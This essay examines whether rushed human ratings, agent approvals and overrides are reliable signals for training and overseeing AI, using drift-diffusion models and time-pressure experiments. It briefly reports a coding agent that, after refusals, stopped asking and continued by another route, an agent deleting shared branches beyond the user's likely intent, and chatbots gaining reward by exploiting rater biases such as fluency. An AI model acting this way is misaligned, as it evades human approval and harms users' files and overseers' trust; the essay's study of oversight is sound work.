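# Are Rushed Human Judgments a Reliable Signal for Training and Overseeing AI?

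## What counts as a rushed judgment, and where AI systems rely on one

AI developers rely on human judgment to train their systems and to oversee them. During training, they pay people to rate a system's outputs, then adjust the system towards the outputs that people rated higher. Once the system is in use, they or their customers ask people to approve what it proposes and to stop it when it goes wrong. Both practices assume that a rating or an approval expresses what the person wants. But people make many of these judgments in seconds, and they do not always stand by decisions made that quickly. Whether such judgments are good enough depends partly on the psychology of hurried decisions and partly on how AI systems collect and use the judgments.

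### Three uses of human judgment

A rater working for a chatbot company sees a question about a tenancy dispute and two answers, one long and warm, the other short and correct. She clicks the one she likes better. Her click is a preference label, a record of which of two AI outputs a person judged better.

The way such labels train a model owes much to Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, who worked with simulated robots and Atari games. Their contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of a task, then compared several hundred to several thousand pairs of video clips, each clip one or two seconds long. The average comparison took them 3 to 5 seconds. A neural network, the reward model, learned to predict their choices. It gives each clip a total score, r, and turns two scores into a probability:

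P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

Two clips with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, while a lead of one point raises the higher-scoring clip's chance to 73% and a lead of two raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores so that these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The robot or game player then practises using scores from the reward model, which can score far more behaviour than any person could watch. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies the same method to written answers instead of clips, training a chatbot to score well on a model of human approval.

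Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability of either choice at 95%. This accounts for random errors, which average out over thousands of labels, but not for bias, meaning error with a consistent direction. If hurried raters lean towards the longer answer, the reward model learns to reward length, and more labels of the same kind reinforce that pattern. The labels also record little about how confident raters were. Raters can call two clips equally good, and pairs they say they cannot compare are dropped. Otherwise, a reluctant choice counts as much as a confident one.

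The second use arises with AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a computer's command line. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case, in which a coding agent stops midway through a job to ask if it can run a command or change some code, and the developer says yes or no. In an example from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a user asked the company's coding agent to "clean up old branches" (old parallel versions of a program). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. An approval prompt shows the developer such a command before it runs, and some tools also offer to allow similar actions for the rest of the session. Refusing an action blocks it but doesn't necessarily stop the agent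 from pursuing the same plan. One developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) had turned down several requests, after which the agent stopped asking and carried on by another route.

The third is an override, a human decision to reject, reverse or stop what an AI system recommends or does. For example, a hospital's software recommends sending a man with chest pain home, but an emergency doctor notices that he is grey and sweating and admits him. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to override high-risk systems. An agent that needs approval waits until somebody answers, but a system that people can override may go ahead without an answer, so a doctor too busy to form her own view has in effect agreed.

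Mistakes also do different amounts of harm in the three settings. One careless label among many thousands hardly matters unless other raters err in the same direction. But a careless approval can lead to the branches being deleted, and more careful approvals later won't offset that.

### Deadlines, free choice and habit

A judgment can be quick because of time pressure, which strictly means that an experimenter, an employer or a situation gives someone less time than they would choose to take. One developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues described having three hours to deliver a piece of work and said, "I'm not going to read anything." The developer planned to let the agent generate the code, test it and ship it. Unlike an experiment that allows five seconds for each question, this deadline covered the whole job and left the developer to decide what to skip.

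A judgment can also be quick because the person needs no more time. A rater comparing a good answer with one in the wrong language needs only a second or so. In drift-diffusion models, which treat a choice as evidence accumulating until it reaches a threshold, easy choices are fast because the evidence reaches the threshold sooner. Most of the 3-to-5-second judgments by Christiano and colleagues' contractors may have been quick for this reason, since a two-second clip contains so little. Pay makes rushed judgments harder to define, because a rater who earns a fixed sum per comparison has no deadline but earns less per hour if she thinks for longer.

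Habituation is the loss of attention to a prompt that someone has seen many times. The standard definition, which the medical review *Habituation to pain* takes from Rankin and colleagues, is a response that weakens with repetition, for reasons other than tired senses or muscles. The response can recover over time. Computer security researchers have studied the effect closely. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings* reports an experiment in which the time people spent on a message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 within three exposures. Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020) found in *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects* that brain responses to repeated warnings weaken too. *When information security depends on font size* notes that people can also lose attention to warnings they have never seen, if these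 look like familiar ones. Another of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees began by worrying about an agent's permission requests, found that they were all much alike, and "stopped caring". Anthropic calls this approval fatigue, though "fatigue" is not quite accurate under the definition above.

Evidence about one of these may not apply to the others. An experimenter who assigns a deadline at random can attribute the difference between the groups to the deadline. When raters choose their own speed, they answer easy questions quickly, so if the fast labels in a dataset are the accurate ones, the most likely reason is that they came from easy pairs. That doesn't show that raters can safely work faster, because a deadline forces the same pace on the hard pairs. Similarly, an experiment in which a five-second limit makes people's judgments worse is weak evidence about a rater who took five seconds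 because she was done.

A developer who is habituated to permission prompts may click "allow" without reading, even with plenty of time. More time would not help, although a rest from the prompts or a prompt that looks different might. It is unclear whether such a click reflects a judgment whose quality could be assessed. Some permission systems learn from a user's past decisions, and Salerno and colleagues argue for this reason that repeated clicks on "allow" should not by themselves count as evidence that the user wants the same decision made automatically in future. A developer can also be late, bored with the prompts and quite sure of the answer all at once, and the very high approval rates in deployed agents are consistent with any of the three.

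### What a considered judgment is

Calling a hurried judgment unreliable requires a standard to compare it with, and the usual candidate comes from moral philosophy. In *A Theory of Justice* (revised edition, 1999; first published 1971), John Rawls defines considered judgments as those people make in circumstances where the common excuses for a mistake do not apply. The person has the ability and the opportunity to decide correctly, and wants to do so, or at least has no desire not to. Rawls sets aside judgments that people make hesitantly or with little confidence, when they are upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain one way or the other. He adds that these criteria resemble the ones that pick out considered judgments of any kind, which gives some support for applying them to judgments about chatbot answers and shell commands.

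Two decades before the book, Rawls had set out a stricter list in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951). A considered judgment there has to meet seven conditions:

1. The judge will not suffer for the verdict, for example through punishment.
2. The judge does not stand to gain from it in any immediate, personal way.
3. The case involves an actual conflict of interests, preferably an ordinary one and not an especially hard one. Hypothetical cases do not count.
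4. A careful inquiry into the facts came first, and everyone concerned had a fair chance to put their side.
5. The judge feels certain.
6. Competent judges, at other times and places, decide similar cases the same way.
7. The judge did not get there by consciously applying ethical principles. Rawls wants to use these judgments to test principles, and the test would otherwise be circular.

He calls judgments that meet the last condition intuitive, but says he does not mean impulsive, since an intuitive judgment may follow a long investigation.

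Neither version sets a minimum time. A doctor who has examined her patient and seen a hundred similar cases might meet most of the conditions in ten seconds, while a rater who hesitates for ten minutes over a subject she knows nothing about fails those on factual inquiry and certainty. Haste most clearly undermines the fourth condition, inquiry into the facts. The other conditions cause problems for AI oversight that are unrelated to speed. For example, the doctor may fear a lawsuit, and the developer with a release due gains by saying yes. The third condition would also exclude the invented life-and-death dilemmas used in much of the laboratory research on hurried moral judgment.

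Philosophers have objected to some of these exclusions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* reports Joseph Raz's objection that a lack of confidence makes a judgment likely to be abandoned on reflection but is no reason to dismiss it beforehand. This matters for AI training, because a company that dropped every hesitant label would mostly be dropping the hard questions. Others object to excluding judgments in which a person has a stake. Edward (2022), in *Reflective equilibrium, considered moral judgments, and interests*, discusses Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath's example of a person of colour who believes that nobody should receive less consideration for being a person of colour. She has a strong interest in that being true, and Kelly and McGrath think she would be wrong to set the belief aside. Edward replies on Rawls's behalf that she could test principles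 against similar judgments in which she has less at stake, and reach the same result. That may work for a theory of justice, but it is little help when an agent is about to delete a developer's own files and her stake in them is a good reason to listen to her.

So a looser standard suits raters and overseers better. Under it, a considered judgment is one that a person would stand by after enough time, information and calm to think it over. This keeps Rawls's demand for favourable circumstances and drops his demands for certainty and disinterest, but it is somewhat vague. Rawls expected people to revise even their considered judgments by weighing them against general principles until the two agreed, a state he called reflective equilibrium. He doubted that anyone fully reaches it, and he left open whether where a person ends up depends on where they began. Researchers can't observe what a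 rater would think after that process. They can only give her more time or more facts and ask again, and they must decide how much is enough.

### Three tests of reliability

The most direct test of a quick judgment is to ask the same person again later, with more time to think, and see whether the two answers agree. But people remember what they said and like to be consistent, so the answers can agree because the person is sticking to the first one.

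An easier test is stability, meaning whether a person gives the same answer when asked the same question twice under the same conditions. If a rater's quick choice between two answers matches her considered one with probability p, independently each time, her two quick choices agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². For p = 0.8 that is 68%, so a rater who contradicts herself on about a third of repeated items may still match her considered choice four times in five. But p = 0.2 also gives 68%. The test detects random error but not consistent bias, and a developer who allows everything without reading it would pass perfectly.

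One can check a judgment for correctness when there is a fact to check it against, such as whether the command deletes shared branches or whether the man with chest pain is having a heart attack. No such fact settles which of two condolence letters is kinder. A doctor may also think long and calmly and still be wrong, so a considered judgment is not always a correct one. Approvals and overrides can often be checked against the facts. For many preference labels, agreement with later judgment is the best test available, and stability is the cheapest for a company to measure.

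### How laboratories produce haste

Most experiments on hurried judgment start from dual-process theory, which holds that people have a fast, automatic, effortless way of thinking and a slow, controlled, effortful one. For example, suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The fast answer is that the ball costs ten cents, but working it out gives the correct answer, five cents. In the standard version of the theory, slow thinking checks the fast answer and corrects it where necessary. Isler and Yilmaz (2022) note in *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?* that newer versions describe a more complicated relationship between the two.

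If that picture is roughly right, an experimenter can shift people towards fast thinking by limiting the time or mental capacity that slow thinking needs. The most common method is a deadline, typically 5 or 10 seconds per question. The opposite method is a forced delay of 10 or 20 seconds, which encourages slow thinking. Cognitive load occupies people's mental capacity without limiting their time, for example by having them memorise a pattern of dots while they answer. Other studies instruct people to rely on emotion or on reason. In a two-response design, the same person answers immediately under pressure and then again with time to think, which comes closest to testing a quick judgment against a considered one.

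None of this guarantees that anyone thought differently, so careful studies include a manipulation check, a measurement of whether the treatment worked. The simplest check is to time the responses. In Isler and Yilmaz's experiment, with 3,667 participants in Britain, people under no constraint spent a median of 93 seconds on the test questions. A five-second limit per question cut that to 37 seconds. A ten-second forced delay raised it only to 100, presumably because most people were taking nearly that long anyway. If a study compared only those two treatments, with no unconstrained group, almost all of the difference would come from the time pressure, but readers might well attribute it to the delay.

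Answering faster doesn't prove that people thought less. Asking them how they thought is only slightly more reliable, as Isler and Yilmaz point out, because people have limited insight into their own reasoning and tend to give the answer that looks good. Isler and Yilmaz therefore scored performance on questions that, like the bat and ball problem, have a tempting wrong answer. Dropout can also distort the results, because the people who finish a study may differ from those who leave. Of the participants Isler and Yilmaz asked to write eight sentences about a time when intuition had served them well, 203 finished the study and 98 did not, compared with one dropout in the unconstrained group.

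Experiments that rush people with deadlines or distract them with dot patterns represent a hurried rater or a distracted doctor reasonably well. They are a poor model of a developer responding to her four-hundredth approval prompt, because participants are usually seeing the question for the first time.

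## Three ways haste can change a choice

A deadline can make a rater's choices more random, push them in one direction, or lead her to click without reading. A company whose raters become less accurate needs to know which of these has happened, because hiring more raters corrects only random errors. The drift-diffusion model, which psychologists have used since the 1970s to explain quick choices, shows why. The formula that AI developers use to train reward models is a special case of this model.

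### How evidence becomes a choice

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *The Drift Diffusion Model* describes a person who keeps a running total of the evidence for one option over another. Suppose the rater with the tenancy question would, with unlimited time, prefer the short, correct answer to the long, warm one. Her total starts at zero. It moves up, towards the short answer, when she spots a legal mistake in the long one, and down when she notices a kind phrase there. *The Drift Diffusion Model can account for the accuracy and reaction time* (Milosavljevic, Malmaud and colleagues, 2010) suggests that the randomness in such choices arises in roughly this way, because the brain picks out an option's features one after another, partly by chance.

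Over a short time dt, the total changes by v × dt plus a random amount with mean zero and variance dt. The drift, v, is the average speed at which evidence favours the better option, so v is large when she finds one answer much better than the other. She stops when the total reaches a threshold, choosing the short answer at +a and the long one at −a. A cautious person has a large a. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) gives the resulting formulas:

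P(better option chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

Mean decision time = (a / v) × tanh(av)

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. The time formula leaves out the moments she needs to take in the question before evidence starts to accumulate. If she finds the two answers equally good, v is zero, she chooses each half the time, and the mean decision time is a².

The first formula gives odds of exp(2av) to 1 that she chooses the better option. With v = 1 and a = 1, the odds are about 7.4 to 1, so she chooses it about 88% of the time, and she takes 0.76 units of time on average. The units are arbitrary, so only comparisons between times matter.

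Easy comparisons are quick too, so a fast response alone doesn't show that she hurried. If one answer is far better (v = 4) and she keeps a at 1, she needs only 0.25 units of time and is almost always right. If v stays at 1 but she halves her thresholds, she needs 0.23 units, which a log of response times would barely distinguish from 0.25, but she is right only 73% of the time.

The link to reward models takes one line of algebra. Most of them use the Bradley–Terry model, which Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, also take as their model of human preference. It is the formula that turned two scores into a probability in Christiano and colleagues' work. Dividing its top and bottom by exp(r₁) gives

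P(option 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

This is the drift-diffusion formula with a = 1/2 and v = r₁ − r₂. For any other threshold a, the score gap that best fits the choices is 2av. Choices alone therefore reveal only the product of how much better an option is (v) and how much evidence the rater waited for (a). Some newer methods also use decision times, which give extra information about how strong a preference is.

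### When haste adds noise

In the simplest account of hurry, the rater lowers her thresholds and nothing else changes. She still reads both answers and the evidence still favours the better one, but she decides on less of it. Machine learning researchers would call this a higher temperature, which is a number that divides the gap in scores before the formula turns it into a probability. The temperature is 1/(2a), so halving a doubles it.

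With v = 1, lowering a from 1 to 0.5 cuts her accuracy from 88% to 73%. Suppose that 11 raters judge the same pair, make their errors independently, and decide by majority. The majority is wrong about 0.1% of the time when the raters are unhurried and about 5% of the time when they are hurried. This is easy to fix by adding raters, since a majority of 41 hurried raters is about as reliable as a majority of 11 unhurried ones.

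This probably doesn't save any money. The 41 hurried raters take 9.5 units of decision time in total, compared with 8.4 for the 11 unhurried ones, and each extra rater also has to read the question. Hurrying raters makes more sense if the company uses the time to cover more questions, since a reward model learns from patterns across many pairs and can do so without a reliable verdict on each.

Such a model learns the right ranking from hurried labels, but on a compressed scale. The score gap for this pair falls from 2 to 1, and if raters hurry equally on everything, all the other gaps shrink in the same proportion. Uneven hurry is a bigger problem. If raters take their time over short answers but hurry through long ones, a difference in quality that produces a gap of 2 between short answers produces a gap of only 1 between long ones, and a model trained on those scores is rewarded less for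 improving its long answers.

A developer facing an approval prompt normally decides alone, so there is no majority to absorb the 27% of hurried decisions that are wrong.

### When haste adds bias

Now suppose that hurry also changes what the rater attends to. She can see at a glance that the long answer reads smoothly and looks thorough, but finding its legal mistake takes longer. If this adds a pull of 1.5 towards the long, worse answer, the drift falls from +1 to −0.5, so the evidence she gathers favours that answer on average. At a = 0.5, she chooses the better answer only 38% of the time.

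A majority of 11 such raters is wrong about 80% of the time, and a majority of 101 is wrong more than 99% of the time. Adding raters makes the majority more likely to choose the answer they are all pulled towards. Making the raters more cautious without removing the pull would also backfire, because a higher threshold leads to more errors when the drift is negative. At a = 1, their accuracy would be 27%.

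The damage from a weaker pull is harder to see. With a pull of 0.5, the drift is still positive, each hurried rater is right 62% of the time, and a majority vote of many raters gets the pair right. But a reward model learns from the size of the gap between two answers as well as its direction. At a = 0.5, the pull adds half a point to the score of the more fluent answer, even when that answer is also the better one. Collecting more labels makes the estimate of that half-point more precise, and a chatbot trained on the scores can gain it by writing more fluently.

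*A Dynamic Dual Process Model for Binary Choices* offers one mechanism by which a deadline could bias choices, based on dual-process theory's distinction between fast and slow thinking. In the model, evidence accumulates in two stages. Intuition sets the drift in the first stage, and deliberation sets it in the second. The longer someone stays in the first stage, the larger the bias, because more of her choices reach a threshold before deliberation begins.

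A rater may also have a head start towards one option before she reads anything. *Biased sequential sampling underlies the effects of time pressure and delay* (Chen and Krajbich, 2018) models this by letting the running total begin above or below zero. Suppose it begins at −0.25, slightly towards the worse option, with v = 1. An unhurried rater with a = 1 is still right 79% of the time, since later evidence usually outweighs the head start. If haste lowers a to 0.5, her accuracy falls to 46%, which is below chance. The evidence and the head start are unchanged, but at the lower threshold the head start covers half the distance to the wrong answer.

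### When nobody looks

The drift-diffusion model describes someone who considers the options, however briefly. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models an annotator who sometimes answers without considering them. With probability η she attends to the pair and answers according to her preference; otherwise she picks at random. If her careful answers are right with probability p, her overall accuracy is ηp + (1 − η)/2. Christiano and colleagues use the same model, with η = 0.9, when they allow for raters who answer at random 10% of the time.

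Psychologists call such slips lapses, or tremble noise. *Noise in Cognition* classifies them as noise in the response, which enters after the thinking is done. Lapses can produce the same accuracy as hurrying. A rater who reads 60% of pairs with her unhurried accuracy of 88% and guesses at random on the rest is right 73% of the time, the same as the rater who hurries through them all.

Liu and colleagues compare two ways for a company to detect this. It can have an expert label some of the same pairs and count how often the two agree. That works badly where people legitimately differ, since disagreement with the expert may be a matter of taste. For three of the four preference datasets they examined, even the best possible test would need roughly 100 to 500 checked labels per annotator, and a company that could afford that might as well hire the experts to do the labelling. The alternative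 is a stability test, in which the annotator sees some pairs twice. The chance that her two labels match is then

1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

where δ is the chance that she answers at random the second time despite paying attention. An annotator who only flips coins agrees with herself half the time, and an attentive one with steady preferences nearly always does. This test avoids differences of taste, because it compares her only with herself.

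Someone who answers from a fixed habit will still give the same answer when shown a question twice. For preference labels, the company can swap the two answers between showings, so that someone who always clicks the left-hand one contradicts herself. Approval prompts have no equivalent check, because "allow" means the same thing wherever the button is.

Suppose that one agent command in a hundred is harmful. A developer who decided by flipping a coin would refuse half the safe commands, and everyone would soon notice. One who always clicks "allow" is right 99 times out of 100 and agrees with every colleague who does the same. The only sign that she isn't checking the commands is a harmful one that she lets through, and ten more reviewers like her would let it through too.

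The head-start version of the drift-diffusion model can represent this as the limiting case where the total begins at the "allow" threshold and no evidence is needed. Chen and Krajbich suggest that someone who keeps making the same choice may shift her starting point towards it to save time. Most requests from a coding agent are harmless, so a developer has good reason to start closer to "allow", up to the point where she stops reading.

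### What would tell them apart

The first four rows of the table use a pair with v = 1. "Same answer twice" is the chance that one person makes the same choice both times if she answers afresh each time.

| Case | One answer correct | Majority of 101 correct | Same answer twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unhurried (a = 1) | 88% | over 99.9% | 79% |
| Noise (a = 0.5) | 73% | over 99.9% | 61% |
| Bias (a = 0.5, pull of 1.5) | 38% | under 1% | 53% |
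| Coin flips on 40% of pairs | 73% | over 99.9% | 60% |
| Always allows, harmful command | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Hurried reading and occasional coin-flipping are nearly indistinguishable on this pair, but easy pairs separate them. With v = 3, the hurried rater is right 95% of the time, because even a little evidence is enough. The rater who flips a coin on 40% of pairs is right only 80% of the time, because she does so on easy and hard pairs alike. A company could therefore tell the two apart by including comparisons that nobody who read them would get wrong.

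Repeating a question is a poor guide to whether a rater is biased, because how often her answers match depends on the strength of the pull. The biased rater in the table agrees with herself 53% of the time. With a pull of 4, she would choose the worse answer 95% of the time and so agree with herself 91% of the time.

A better test for bias is to take pairs on which unhurried people split evenly and see whether a deadline changes the split. Noise alone leaves it at 50–50, however short the deadline, whereas a pull of 1.5 at a = 0.5 leads people to choose the fluent answer 82% of the time. An uneven split is harder to interpret because noise also moves it towards 50%. If people choose an option 20% of the time without a deadline and 30% with one, they may like it more when hurried, or they may just be making more mistakes.

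### What deadlines changed in experiments

Milosavljevic and colleagues tested the model on eight Caltech students who had not eaten for three hours. The students rated 50 snacks, then made about 750 choices between pairs of them in each of two conditions, knowing that they would have to eat one of their choices. They were told to answer only when sure in one condition and as quickly as possible in the other. In the fast condition, average response time fell from 574 to 426 milliseconds, and the share of choices that went to the higher-rated snack fell from 83.2% to 75.7%.

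The fitted thresholds fell for all eight students, from an average of 0.102 to 0.060 on the researchers' scale. The rate at which a difference in ratings turned into drift barely changed, going from 0.123 to 0.127. This is almost exactly the noise case, except that the drift also seemed to vary more from one choice to the next under pressure, as if the students were judging each snack less precisely. With only eight students, the evidence for that extra variation was weak (p = 0.09). The evidence for a drop in accuracy was also weak, and two students did better in a hurry, one slightly and one considerably. The task also limits the comparison, because choosing between two snacks shown for a fiftieth of a second is not much like comparing two pages of tenancy advice.

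Other studies have found similar effects on thresholds. Chen and Krajbich cite a large body of research in which time pressure narrows the thresholds without affecting drift. In *Optimizing the Color Shapes Task for Ambulatory Assessment and Drift Diffusion Modeling*, cutting the response time limit from 10 seconds to 3 lowered the thresholds in one version of the task.

Olschewski and Rieskamp (2021), in *Distinguishing three effects of time pressure on risk taking*, set out to separate noise from a change in preference. They had 43 people in Basel choose between two gambles at a time, with either 30 seconds or 2 seconds for each choice. People took the riskier gamble 36% of the time with 30 seconds and 40% with 2. The increase could reflect a greater taste for risk, or it could reflect noise, since choosing more randomly would also move the rate towards 50%.

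To decide between these, Olschewski and Rieskamp fitted a model in which a gamble's value is its average payoff plus a term for how spread out the payoffs are. One parameter measures how much a person likes or dislikes the spread, and another how inconsistently they choose. The deadline had almost no effect on how much people liked risk (an estimated 0.01, 95% interval −0.06 to 0.09), but it raised inconsistency from 0.15 to 0.32. A second experiment, in which 60 people each had a time limit based on their own practice times, gave the same result, with inconsistency rising from 0.26 to 0.36.

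That experiment also included pairs in which one gamble was better whatever the person's attitude to risk. People chose the worse gamble more often under time pressure, both when it was the riskier one (9.7% of the time, up from 3.3%) and when it was the safer one (22.5%, up from 16.8%), as we would expect if haste made choices noisier. The results held when Olschewski and Rieskamp replaced their error model with one in which people pick the wrong gamble a fixed share of the time, so the experiments are better evidence against a shift in preference than for any particular kind of noise.

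They did find some sign that people changed their method. In the first experiment, the estimated share of people who compared gambles one payoff at a time, usually starting with the worst, rose from 4% to 23% under time pressure. The second experiment showed a similar but less certain rise, from 21% to 38%. A shortcut like this could bias a rater of chatbot answers if she compares their length first.

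Time pressure can also make people more sensitive to how a choice is worded. In *How Time Pressure Amplifies Framing Effects in Risky Decision-Making*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 26 students a starting sum, such as 60 yuan, and a choice between a certain amount and a gamble worth the same on average. The certain option read "Keep 15 yuan" in some trials and "Lose 45 yuan" in others, though both left the student with 15 yuan. Without a deadline, students gambled 36% of the time under the "keep" wording and 49% under the "lose" wording. With one second to answer, they gambled 11% and 85% of the time. Noise alone would have moved both figures towards 50%, but they moved a long way in opposite directions.

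The size of that effect should be treated with caution. Students received feedback on their winnings after every choice only in the condition without a deadline. In a further analysis of the same experiment, unhurried students gambled 57% or 69% of the time under the "lose" wording, depending on where the options appeared, and neither figure fits with an average of 49%. In a second experiment, 24 students saw one option half a second before the other. The deadline did not reliably enlarge the framing effect overall, and its influence depended on which option came first.

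Other work, however, supports the general finding. Roberts, Teoh and Hutcherson (2021), in *Time to Pay Attention?*, ran a preregistered replication with 40 undergraduates. Time limits shifted people's early attention towards cues that predicted reward and cut short their search for information, and together these changes enlarged the framing effect. *Investigating the origin and consequences of endogenous default options* also reports that time pressure pushed people towards a default, which was the safe option in lotteries with gains and the risky option in lotteries with losses.

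In *How Does Time Pressure Influence Risk Preferences?*, Belli, Carrillat and colleagues collected 213 effects from 83 papers and found that earlier studies disagreed even about the direction of the effect on risk-taking. One plausible reading is that a deadline mostly adds noise when no surface feature favours either option, as with Olschewski and Rieskamp's pie charts of payoffs, and adds bias when one does, as with the word "lose". If so, raters of chatbot answers are closer to the second situation, because they see length, tone and formatting long before they have checked the content.

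People can also be biased in opposite directions. Chen and Krajbich had 102 people make 200 choices about splitting money with a stranger, some within 2 seconds, some only after a 10-second wait, and the rest with no time limit. In one choice, a person could take 95 and leave the stranger 18, or take 85 and leave 21. The deadline made generous people more generous and selfish people more selfish, whereas noise would have brought the two groups closer together. Starting points explained the difference. When Chen and Krajbich fitted the model to the choices made with no time limit, the 56 people who became more selfish under the deadline than after the wait tended to start closer to the selfish option, and the 46 who became more generous tended to start closer to the generous one. Because the two groups were similar in size, the overall average could have barely changed while most people's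 choices shifted.

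## Moral dilemmas answered under time pressure or mental load

Psychologists have tested more than 14,000 people to see whether haste makes moral judgments more rule-bound, and the average effect is either very small or absent. The idea comes from a well-known theory by Joshua Greene, a psychologist at Harvard. He proposed that people who answer quickly tend to follow rules such as "do not kill", while people who think for longer tend to choose whatever saves the most lives. If he is right, a reward model trained on hurried moral judgments would be more rule-bound than the same people would be after reflection. A company could correct for that more easily than if haste pushed people in different or unknown directions.

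### Greene's prediction

Most of the tests use sacrificial dilemmas, in which harming one person would save several. In the switch case, a runaway trolley is heading for five workmen, and you can hit a switch that sends it down another track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, you can stop the trolley only by pushing a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Most people approve of hitting the switch and disapprove of pushing the stranger, though each action kills one person and saves five. Psychologists call the answer that saves more lives utilitarian and the answer that respects a rule or a right deontological, whatever people's reasons for giving it.

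In Greene's dual-process model, automatic emotional responses drive deontological judgments and controlled reasoning drives utilitarian ones. The thought of pushing a man to his death immediately feels wrong. A person can overrule that feeling by weighing five lives against one, but this takes time and effort, and few people do it. The switch case provokes a weaker feeling or none, so people usually decide by comparing the number of lives. A deadline or cognitive load should therefore make utilitarian answers rarer, because it interferes with the slower reasoning. The effect should be clearest in personal dilemmas like the footbridge, where you would seriously injure a particular person yourself rather than redirect an existing threat.

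### The first experiments

Greene and colleagues tested the model in 2008 by giving 82 people a second task while they judged moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, you are hiding from enemy soldiers and must decide whether to smother your crying baby. If you don't, the soldiers will find and kill the whole group, including the baby. According to *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a critique of the model, the text of each dilemma appeared one character at a time with digits scrolling beneath it, and participants under load had to press a key whenever they saw a 5.

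Under mental load, people took 0.75 seconds longer on average to make utilitarian judgments but no longer to make deontological ones, and the share of each stayed the same. Greene and colleagues had predicted that load would make utilitarian judgments slower, rarer or both, so they counted the delay as support.

The delay has other possible explanations. Scientific American's *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* points out that the distracting task and the utilitarian answer both involve numbers, so people may have been rechecking how many lives were at stake. Greene and colleagues suggested that participants kept their answers the same by pushing through the distraction, but the article objects that this makes sense only if they already knew which answer they wanted. *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues, 2016) reviews other research, which found that utilitarian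 answers are slower in dilemmas where few people give them, but no slower where opinion divides evenly. A drift-diffusion model would predict roughly this pattern, since many of the people who give a rare answer found the case hard, and hard choices take longer. In 2009 Greene accepted that a reanalysis had overturned his interpretation of his earliest response-time data.

In *Time and moral judgment* (2011), Suter and Hertwig limited how long people had to answer. In the first experiment, 67 psychology students in Basel read each dilemma, which took 27 or 28 seconds on average. A new screen then asked if the proposed action was morally right. One group had 8 seconds to answer and used less than 3. The other had to wait 3 minutes before answering. In a second experiment, 80 students set their own pace after being told either to answer quickly and intuitively or to take as long as they liked.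 Those told to answer quickly averaged 4.5 seconds, and the others averaged 12.

Both experiments supported Greene's view. In the first, when harming one person was the means of saving the others, hurried students rejected the harm 52% of the time and unhurried students 31%. In the second, the figures were 50% and 32%. Time pressure made no reliable difference in the other dilemmas, where the harm was a side effect or the student would not use physical force.

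The hurried students were probably not just guessing, although guessing would also move answers towards 50%. They would have had to guess on nearly all of these dilemmas and on almost none of the side-effect ones, where they rejected the harm only 21% of the time. However, the samples were small, and the result rests on three dilemmas. The answers of an extra group of 34 students also fit the theory badly. These students spent the three minutes on a distracting task and then answered intuitively, yet they rejected the harm 31% of the time, just like the students who had been told to deliberate. Suter and Hertwig suggest that the distracted students had been thinking unconsciously. If so, something other than effortful reasoning changed the answers.

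### Larger tests

Tinghög and colleagues ran a much bigger experiment on time pressure, with 1,102 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States. Half had to answer each dilemma within 35 seconds, and the other half had to wait 35 seconds before answering. Besides the switch and footbridge cases, participants judged a case in which a hospital watchman can divert deadly fumes from a room with three patients to a room with one, and another in which passengers can keep a lifeboat afloat by throwing out an injured man who will die anyway.

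| Dilemma | Utilitarian answers, 35-second limit | Utilitarian answers, 35-second wait | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 66% | 59% | 0.016 |
| Footbridge | 25% | 15% | below 0.001 |
| Fumes | 59% | 55% | 0.28 |
| Lifeboat | 46% | 51% | 0.06 |
| All four | 48.6% | 45.3% | 0.10 |

People in a hurry gave slightly more utilitarian answers overall, though the difference could easily be chance. The largest change was a rise in utilitarian answers to the footbridge case, where Greene's theory most clearly predicts a fall. Judging by the reported percentages, about 20 of the 543 hurried participants seem to have run out of time on each dilemma. Even if all of them would have refused to push the stranger, 24% of the hurried group would still have approved of pushing.

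No single tendency explains all four rows. Random answering could account for the footbridge result but not the switch result. If hurried people answered at random 29% of the time, approval would rise from 15% to 25% in the footbridge case but fall from 59% to 56% in the switch case, where it actually rose to 66%.

With 35 seconds to read and answer a dilemma, someone who read at the pace of Suter and Hertwig's students would have had about seven seconds left to decide. That is close to the limit in Suter and Hertwig's experiment, but faster readers would have had longer. Tinghög and colleagues checked their method with a puzzle in which people imagine trying to draw a coloured jellybean from one of two bowls. The larger bowl holds more coloured beans, but the smaller one gives a better chance of drawing one. Under time pressure, 34% chose the larger bowl, compared with 18% after a delay.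 But the puzzle had a 7-second limit and they ran it in a separate session, so the result doesn't show that 35 seconds was short enough to affect answers to the dilemmas.

Their second experiment, with 311 Swedish students, used mental effort instead. Some students first watched a video while trying to ignore words on the screen. Others did this and also remembered seven-digit numbers while answering. These students gave utilitarian answers 46% of the time, compared with 51% for the comparison group. This time the difference was in Greene's direction, but it could again be chance (p = 0.11), and the sample was too small to detect a weak effect reliably.

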